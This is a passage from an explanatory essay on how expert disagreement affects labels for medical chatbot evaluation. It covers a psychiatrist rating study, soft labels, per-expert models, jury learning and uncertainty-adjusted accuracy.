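| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards and found three different outlooks. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and did not mark it down for missing a chance to help. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold reply counted as a failure. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. A chatbot cannot see these, so Expert C wanted it to state its limits. The researchers consider all three outlooks legitimate in psychiatry.

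The experts' outlooks differed most on "boundaries", which covers how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits and when the user needs a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C gave high ratings only to replies that reminded the user that the reply came from an AI, and rated 332 of the 360 replies 2. A rated 163 replies 4 where C rated them 2, giving an average of 3. In the rubric, a 3 means that the reply includes a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", but is still slightly too directive, a description that neither psychiatrist chose for these replies.

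A constant difference in strictness between raters is enough to make alpha negative. If two raters gave every reply a 4 and the third gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no rater's scores rose when another's fell. The boundaries ratings look much more like this than like the pattern Jafari and colleagues infer from the negative alpha, in which one psychiatrist scored a reply high when the others scored it low.

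Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most divisive. The average distance of the three ratings from their mean was 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. For comparison, ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67, and ratings of 3, 4 and 4 give 0.44. The paper calls suicide and self-harm the areas of greatest disagreement, but its figure for hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602. The differences between topics are modest, and splits as wide as 1 against 5 cannot have been typical.

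### What a second round could have shown

Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither better measurement nor more raters could resolve these disagreements. Stanford HAI, which helped fund the work, quotes Jafari in its article *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) as saying that averaging fails whether there are three experts or 1,000. The paper itself is more cautious in places, calling the result an existence proof and saying that other panels need to replicate it.

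The psychiatrists' only discussion was a 90-minute session before the study began, when they went over the rubric and compared practice ratings. They then rated the 360 replies alone, and never saw one another's ratings or had a chance to revise their own. The researchers are sceptical of adjudication partly because there may be no correct answer to find. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers also say that long discussion might produce conformity and that some experts would have to abandon their clinical philosophy.

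These are good reasons to avoid a procedure that has to end in agreement, but weaker reasons to avoid a second round like the RAND/UCLA method's, which lets experts keep their original ratings. That kind of round could have shown how many of the disagreements had a simpler cause than clinical philosophy, and at least three details suggest that some did.

The first is the wording of the boundaries scale. A rating of 2 means both that the reply has "no disclaimer" and that it oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A reply that refers the user to a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description, so Expert A could reasonably choose 4 and Expert C could choose 2. If the rubric had asked about the disclaimer and the referral separately, the psychiatrists might have agreed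 on both. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but that dispute would have been visible in the data.

The psychiatrists also had to imagine who was asking, and Expert B pointed out that a colleague might picture a different person. As with the child's fever, giving the experts a few more facts about the user could remove some of this disagreement before anyone discusses it.

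The harm ratings may also have been misinterpreted. On the printed scale, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so Expert C's averages above 4.7 indicate that this expert saw the least harm in the replies. The paper's discussion treats high scores as meaning more harm and concludes that Expert C had a consistently severe view of the chatbots. If Expert C used the scale as printed, that conclusion is wrong, and the case for three unified outlooks is weaker. Asking the psychiatrists to explain a few of these ratings to one another would probably have exposed the problem.

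A second round could not have shown which psychiatrist was right. If the psychiatrists had converged, the researchers would have needed the tests described earlier, such as a delayed blind repeat, to tell persuasion from pressure. Continued disagreement would have shown only that one meeting did not change their minds. A second round also could not have shown how common each outlook is, because only one psychiatrist represented each. The three also differed in specialty and years of practice. Each rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how consistent their individual ratings were.

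Stanford HAI reports that the researchers polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference session, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. This makes it unlikely that the original three were simply an unusual panel. But the article gives no counts, and the audience answered at a presentation of the study's findings. Clinicians in the chatbot suicide-risk study described in the first section, however, reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 with a rubric. Experts can therefore agree on some questions about this subject, and the choice of question probably matters a great deal.

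### Soft labels and the loss function

A *soft label* records how the experts split. If two physicians pass the fever reply and one flags an error, the label is two thirds "no error" and one third "error". *The problem with the ‘truth’*, an article on diagnosing endometriosis, recommends soft labels when radiologists interpret the same ultrasound sign differently.

Training on soft labels requires almost no change to the usual method. Most classifiers learn by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a yes-or-no question is

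loss = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the model's predicted probability of an error and q is the label. With a majority label, q is 0 or 1. With a soft label, it can be any number between them. The table gives the loss on the fever reply for several predictions.

| Model's probability of an error | Loss with majority label (q = 0) | Loss with soft label (q = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.54 |
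| 10% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 33% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 1.57 |

Training on the majority label pushes the model to be as sure as possible that the reply is fine. With the soft label, the model does best by predicting a 33% chance that it isn't, and is penalised heavily for being almost certain either way. Using a soft label made from vote shares is equivalent to including the reply three times in the training data, once with each physician's answer, so it involves no judgement about who was right.

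The same table shows how majority labels can distort a test. A model that predicts 1% scores much better against the majority label than one that predicts 33%, even though 33% matches the panel's split exactly. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) calls this a hidden selection bias against models that predict realistic uncertainty, and recommends metrics that compare probabilities directly.

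Soft labels can also include the doubt an expert expresses within a single answer. Suppose three dermatologists look at a rash. The first lists eczema, then psoriasis. The second lists only psoriasis, and the third lists eczema, then ringworm. If a first choice counts 1 and a second choice counts 1/2, as in the study of pooled diagnoses by Barnett and colleagues, eczema gets 2 points, psoriasis 1.5 and ringworm 0.5. Dividing by the total of 4 gives a soft label of 50% eczema, 37.5% psoriasis and 12.5% ringworm.

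### A prediction for each expert

A soft label records how many experts disagreed but not which ones. In the five-physician example from the section on statistical models, D and E flag every reply that sends the child to an emergency department, so those replies get a soft label of 40% "error". A reply gets the same label if any two of the five happen to notice a wrong dose. A model trained on these labels cannot learn that the first kind of split is predictable from which physicians labelled the reply.

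Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, keep that information by training a neural network to predict each doctor's label separately. A network like this normally has one set of outputs, which gives the probability of each possible label. Theirs has one set per doctor, and all the sets share the rest of the network. To classify a new image, the network predicts each doctor's label and averages the predictions. After that training, it can also learn how much weight to give each modelled doctor, so that unreliable ones count for less.

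The extra outputs add little to the size of the model. If the shared part of a network summarises each reply in 500 numbers, a yes-or-no output for one physician adds only 501 parameters. Guan and colleagues expected this design to work better than training on the doctors' average, because individual answers contain more information. But their method also learns how much weight to give each doctor. If the project learns those weights from majority labels, it will again give less weight to the consistent minority, physicians D and E.

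Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) make a related argument in *Dealing with Disagreements* about subjective tasks such as identifying hate speech. Different people usually label different items, so two sentences with similar content can get opposite majority labels because different annotators saw them. Each annotator may have been consistent, but these contradictions act as noise when a model is trained on the majority labels. Modelling annotators separately preserves each person's pattern of judgements.

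The method needs enough labels from each person. If there are too few, one solution is to group people who tend to agree, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does for subjective language tasks, and predict each group's answer. The labels also have to vary. A model of Expert C's boundaries ratings could be right 92% of the time by predicting 2 for every reply. That leaves only 28 ratings with any information about what would have satisfied Expert C.

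Once a model can predict individual experts' answers, someone has to decide whose predictions to use. In *jury learning*, which Jafari and colleagues recommend and credit to Gordon and colleagues, the model's user decides by specifying who should sit on an imaginary jury. The model predicts each juror's answer, and the jury's combined answer becomes the output.

Suppose the model predicts that 20% of general practitioners and 70% of emergency physicians would flag the fever reply. A jury of eight general practitioners and four emergency physicians would average 4.4 flags out of 12, so the reply would usually pass. With four general practitioners and eight emergency physicians, the average rises to 6.4, and a majority for flagging the reply becomes more likely than a majority for passing it. An ordinary training set also has a mix of specialties, but whoever recruited the panel fixed that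 mix, often without thinking about it, while jury learning lets a hospital see and change it.

It also lets users keep changing the jury until they get the answer they want, so a project should choose the jury before seeing the results and publish its composition. A prediction about a group is only as reliable as the sample it is based on. With data from three psychiatrists, a 12-member jury of "culturally informed" psychiatrists would consist of Expert C repeated 12 times.

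Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical outlook before rating, then storing that outlook with each rating. Crisis hotline operators could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits callers in immediate danger. Anyone might write to a general chatbot, and the researchers say that choosing an outlook during a conversation remains unsolved.

### "Uncertain" labels and recorded dissent

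Projects that need a single category per item can add one for disagreement, so that contested items are not forced into "yes" or "no". *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) had online workers judge whether described events were plausible. It uses an answer as the label only if at least 70% of raters gave it, and labels all other items "disagreement". With a panel of three, that rule requires all three to agree, because two out of three is only 67%.

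A classifier can learn this extra category like any other, so it can help flag cases that a person should check. But the category does not show which way opinion leaned. Like "uncertain" in the RAND/UCLA method, it also does not show whether the raters were unsure or firmly divided. The plausibility dataset keeps this information because it also includes the individual ratings and their distributions.

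Another option is to keep the majority label and attach the minority's opinion, as courts do. The record for the fever reply might read: "No error, 2 to 1. Dissent: sends a child with no warning signs to an emergency department. Dissenter kept this view after discussion." Existing training software can use the majority label and ignore the rest. A tester can later remove disputed items, report them separately or search the reasons for a particular objection. But the dissents won't affect a model trained on the majority labels unless someone uses them.

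Majority labels often hide disagreement, even in specialist diagnosis. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025) reports that at least five pathologists agreed on a diagnosis in 720 of 792 cases, but the panel was unanimous in only 424. A dataset with only the majority diagnosis would therefore hide the disagreement in 296 of the 720 cases. The panel was unanimous on 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas.

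Projects should store each person's labels separately, because others may be unable to recover them later. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared models with individual dermatologists using SCIN, a public collection of photographs that people took of their own skin. The researchers had to reconstruct which dermatologist had given which diagnosis from the published labels, and could use only 78 of 318 suitable cases. Dermatologists had given more diagnoses per case and been less confident in those 78 than in the 240 excluded cases, so the test no longer represented the original collection.

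### Scoring a model when the reference is uncertain

Keeping the disagreement complicates testing, because accuracy normally means the share of answers that match the reference. In *Discrepancy Ratio*, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues point out that earlier research had focused more on training with unreliable labels than on evaluation.

The comparison with individual dermatologists used *leave-one-out* scoring, which doesn't require a correct answer. The tester sets aside one expert's answers, measures how well those answers and the model's each match the remaining experts' answers, and repeats this for each expert. A model that agrees with the remaining experts as often as the set-aside expert does is about as typical as a member of the panel. This doesn't show that the model is right, since it could share the panel's mistakes.

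Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, instead account for uncertainty about the reference labels when calculating accuracy. Three physicians voting to pass or flag a reply are a small sample of the profession, so a two-to-one vote leaves it unclear what most physicians would say. If every possible split of opinion across the profession was equally likely before the vote, a two-to-one vote to pass implies a 69% chance that most physicians would pass the reply. After a unanimous vote to pass, the chance is 94%.

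The *uncertainty-adjusted accuracy* gives the model these fractions instead of a 1 or a 0. Suppose a test has 75 replies that all three physicians passed and 25 that they passed by two to one. A model that passes all 100 has an ordinary accuracy of 100%. Its adjusted accuracy is 0.75 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.69, or about 87.5%. This is the highest score possible on this test, because the other 12.5 points reflect doubt about the reference.

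Stutz and colleagues applied this to a harder problem, choosing among 419 skin conditions using three photographs per case. Several dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses for each case. Earlier work had combined these rankings with the 1, 1/2, 1/3 weighting and treated the top condition as correct. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to draw 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions in each case, each compatible with the dermatologists' rankings. For each draw, they checked whether the most probable condition was among a classifier's three guesses. The adjusted accuracy is the average of these results over all draws and cases.

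In one case, six dermatologists disagreed mainly over whether a mark was a haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) or melanoma. A classifier whose three guesses included haemangioma but not melanoma was correct in 70% of the draws, while a classifier that listed both was correct in every draw. If the test had used only the most likely condition, and that had been haemangioma, both classifiers would have been counted as correct.

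The researchers evaluated four classifiers this way. Each of the 1,000 draws is a complete set of reference labels. For at least a quarter of the cases, the top-ranked condition changed noticeably between draws. A classifier's accuracy could differ by up to 4% between the most and least favourable sets, which can be enough to change which of two similar models looks better. The usual method, with one fixed label per case, typically gave a higher score than the adjusted method and did not show this range.

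When the researchers required a classifier's top two or three guesses to match the reference's top two or three exactly, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the classifiers changed. The classifiers had learned to include the most likely condition but were poor at choosing the others. The researchers worry that a seemingly random second or third suggestion could frighten a patient.

Even after the 419 conditions were grouped into low, medium and high risk, many cases still had evidence for more than one level. A developer who wants to report accuracy on high-risk cases must therefore first decide which cases count as high-risk.

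The adjusted score depends on how much the tester trusts the experts. In the simple example, counting each physician's vote as ten votes would raise the 69% to 96%. Stutz and colleagues say that nobody knows the right level of trust, so they report results for a range of levels. The score also depends on the statistical model. Under a second model, the classifier that left out melanoma was correct in 52% of the draws instead of 70%. A project that uses this method should publish its assumptions and choose them before comparing models.

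The method is easiest to justify in dermatology because each patient has some condition, even if photographs cannot reveal it. Two dermatologists who informally reviewed the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. When physicians disagree about emergency visits, the same calculation estimates what most of them think, which may be useful but isn't the probability that a reply is wrong.

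### The critique of consensus labels

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, make the broadest case against single labels. They reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They argue that people produce "ground truth" through a series of choices, including whom to recruit and how to combine answers, and that the finished label hides those choices. In their view, statistical models that treat annotators as noisy sensors mistake differing perspectives for errors. Physicians D and E, who got low scores for a consistent professional view, are an example.

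The review also warns that annotators tend to accept a model's plausible suggestions, and that poorly paid workers may give the answer they think the client wants. Both would raise agreement without improving the labels.

Most of the disagreements it discusses, however, are between people with different backgrounds. It cites research showing that people are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and that men's judgements of street safety miss risks that women experience. In these tasks, the project is often meant to measure the reaction itself, so someone who finds a street frightening has not made a mistake that a better-trained person would correct. A fair panel should therefore include the people the label will affect.

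Experts have authority because of what they know. A project asks a physician about paracetamol because physicians know the safe interval between doses, and a panel balanced by age and background could still overlook an unsafe one. An expert's dissent belongs in the data if the expert can defend it with evidence or a recognised professional aim. This test is stricter than the one for a lay rater's reaction, which may only need to be sincere.

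The two kinds of disagreement can overlap. Expert C's standards came partly from attention to users' cultures, and Jafari and colleagues point out that patients and carers may judge replies differently from psychiatrists. Patients have a reasonable claim to be heard on whether a chatbot should send people to hospital, but not on the correct dose of a drug, so a project may need a different panel for each question.

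Munir and colleagues themselves used consensus to choose the papers for their review. A paper went forward if two of three reviewers agreed, and the team discussed disagreements until they reached a decision. Consensus was sensible here because their criteria were written down and each paper had to be either included or excluded.

### The case for a single label

The main objection to soft labels is that they preserve oversights as well as legitimate dissent. If only one of three physicians notices that the fever reply recommends paracetamol every two hours, the soft label gives a one-third probability of an error, even though the reply is plainly wrong. In Cecil and Freedman's study, individual readers caught 21% of errors, so a model that learned to match such readers would give a typical real error a probability of only about 21%. Lowering the alarm threshold could catch more of these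 errors, but it would also flag replies that a fifth of physicians object to on principle.

Vote shares can also be misleading when experts tend to make the same mistakes. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that both AI models and dermatologists tended to misclassify. The dermatologists' kappa with the reference labels was 0.08, while their agreement with one another was 0.275 on a related measure. The researchers chose the images for being difficult, so low figures were inevitable, but a soft label made from these dermatologists' votes would often have favoured the wrong diagnosis.

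Even if no physician makes a slip, three votes are too few to estimate opinion in the wider profession accurately. If a third of all physicians would flag a reply, the share in a random panel of three has a standard error of 27 percentage points. Reducing that to five points would take about 89 physicians. This is less of a problem in training, because a model can learn from many similar replies, and 1,000 replies with three votes each provide 3,000 votes. It remains a problem when a tester wants to know whether one reply is contested.

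Some dissent is also out of date. A physician who learned an old conversion factor for methadone can defend it by citing an old guideline, but a hospital has good reason to want its system to follow the current one. Professional bodies write guidelines partly so that patients get consistent advice from different doctors. A developer who adopts a guideline and names it is making a legitimate choice.

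Finally, a deployed system has to act. A chatbot must either send a child to hospital or not, even if the label is one third. If the one third is the probability of a real error, a standard rule is to flag the reply when the probability of an error times the harm of missing it exceeds the probability of no error times the harm of a false alarm. At one third, that means flagging the reply whenever a miss is more than twice as harmful as a false alarm. Storing the probability instead of a fixed label has the advantage of leaving this decision to people who know the harms. But if a third of physicians simply hold a different view, the number measures opinion, and someone still has to decide how much weight the minority deserves.

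Jafari and colleagues suggest that strong disagreement should trigger more cautious behaviour or human review. Review is a good option when someone is available to do it. Caution is harder to define, because in the fever case two physicians think the hospital visit is the cautious option and the third thinks it does harm. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem in mental health, where referring people elsewhere too readily can hurt those with little access to professional care.

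A model trained to earn a high average rating does not have to produce average replies, which is one answer to the claim, quoted by Stanford HAI, that averaging steers a model "toward no one's ideal at all". Suppose one reply gets a 5 from Expert A and a 1 from Expert C, while another gets a 4 from both. The second has the higher average, so training favours the reply that both find good. A reply that recommends a doctor and also mentions that it comes from an AI might well satisfy both psychiatrists. Averaging works much less well when the experts' aims conflict and no reply can satisfy both.

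### Removing slips before storing the split

A project can give some items a single label and others a soft label. The experts can discuss the items on which they split and then judge them again in private, and the project can store whatever disagreement is left. In an invented example, one of three physicians has flagged each of 100 replies. The table shows what would happen if discussion corrected every slip and left every legitimate dissent unchanged.

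| Reason for the split | Replies | Share voting "error" at first | Share voting "error" after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two physicians overlooked an error | 60 | 1/3 | All |
| One physician raised a false alarm | 15 | 1/3 | None |
| They disagree about emergency visits | 25 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A majority vote on the first answers would label all 100 replies "no error", including the 60 with real errors. Soft labels from the first answers would be the same for all 100. After discussion, 75 replies have an ordinary label, and only the other 25 need soft labels.

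In real discussions, some physicians will give up a view they could have defended, and others will keep a mistaken one. In the sleep study, 37% of the disputed windows remained unresolved after review, and some of those may have been ordinary errors. The project should therefore store the answers from before and after the discussion, with the reasons. If the emergency-visit objections disappear from the second set although nobody argued against them, the first set is probably the better record of what the physicians think.

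The 25 remaining replies all raise the question of whether a chatbot should send a feverish child with no warning signs to an emergency department. The project can ask 89 physicians that question once and use their answers for all 25 replies. This takes 89 judgements instead of the 2,225 needed if all 89 judged each reply, and it gives a much better estimate of professional opinion than three votes on each reply.
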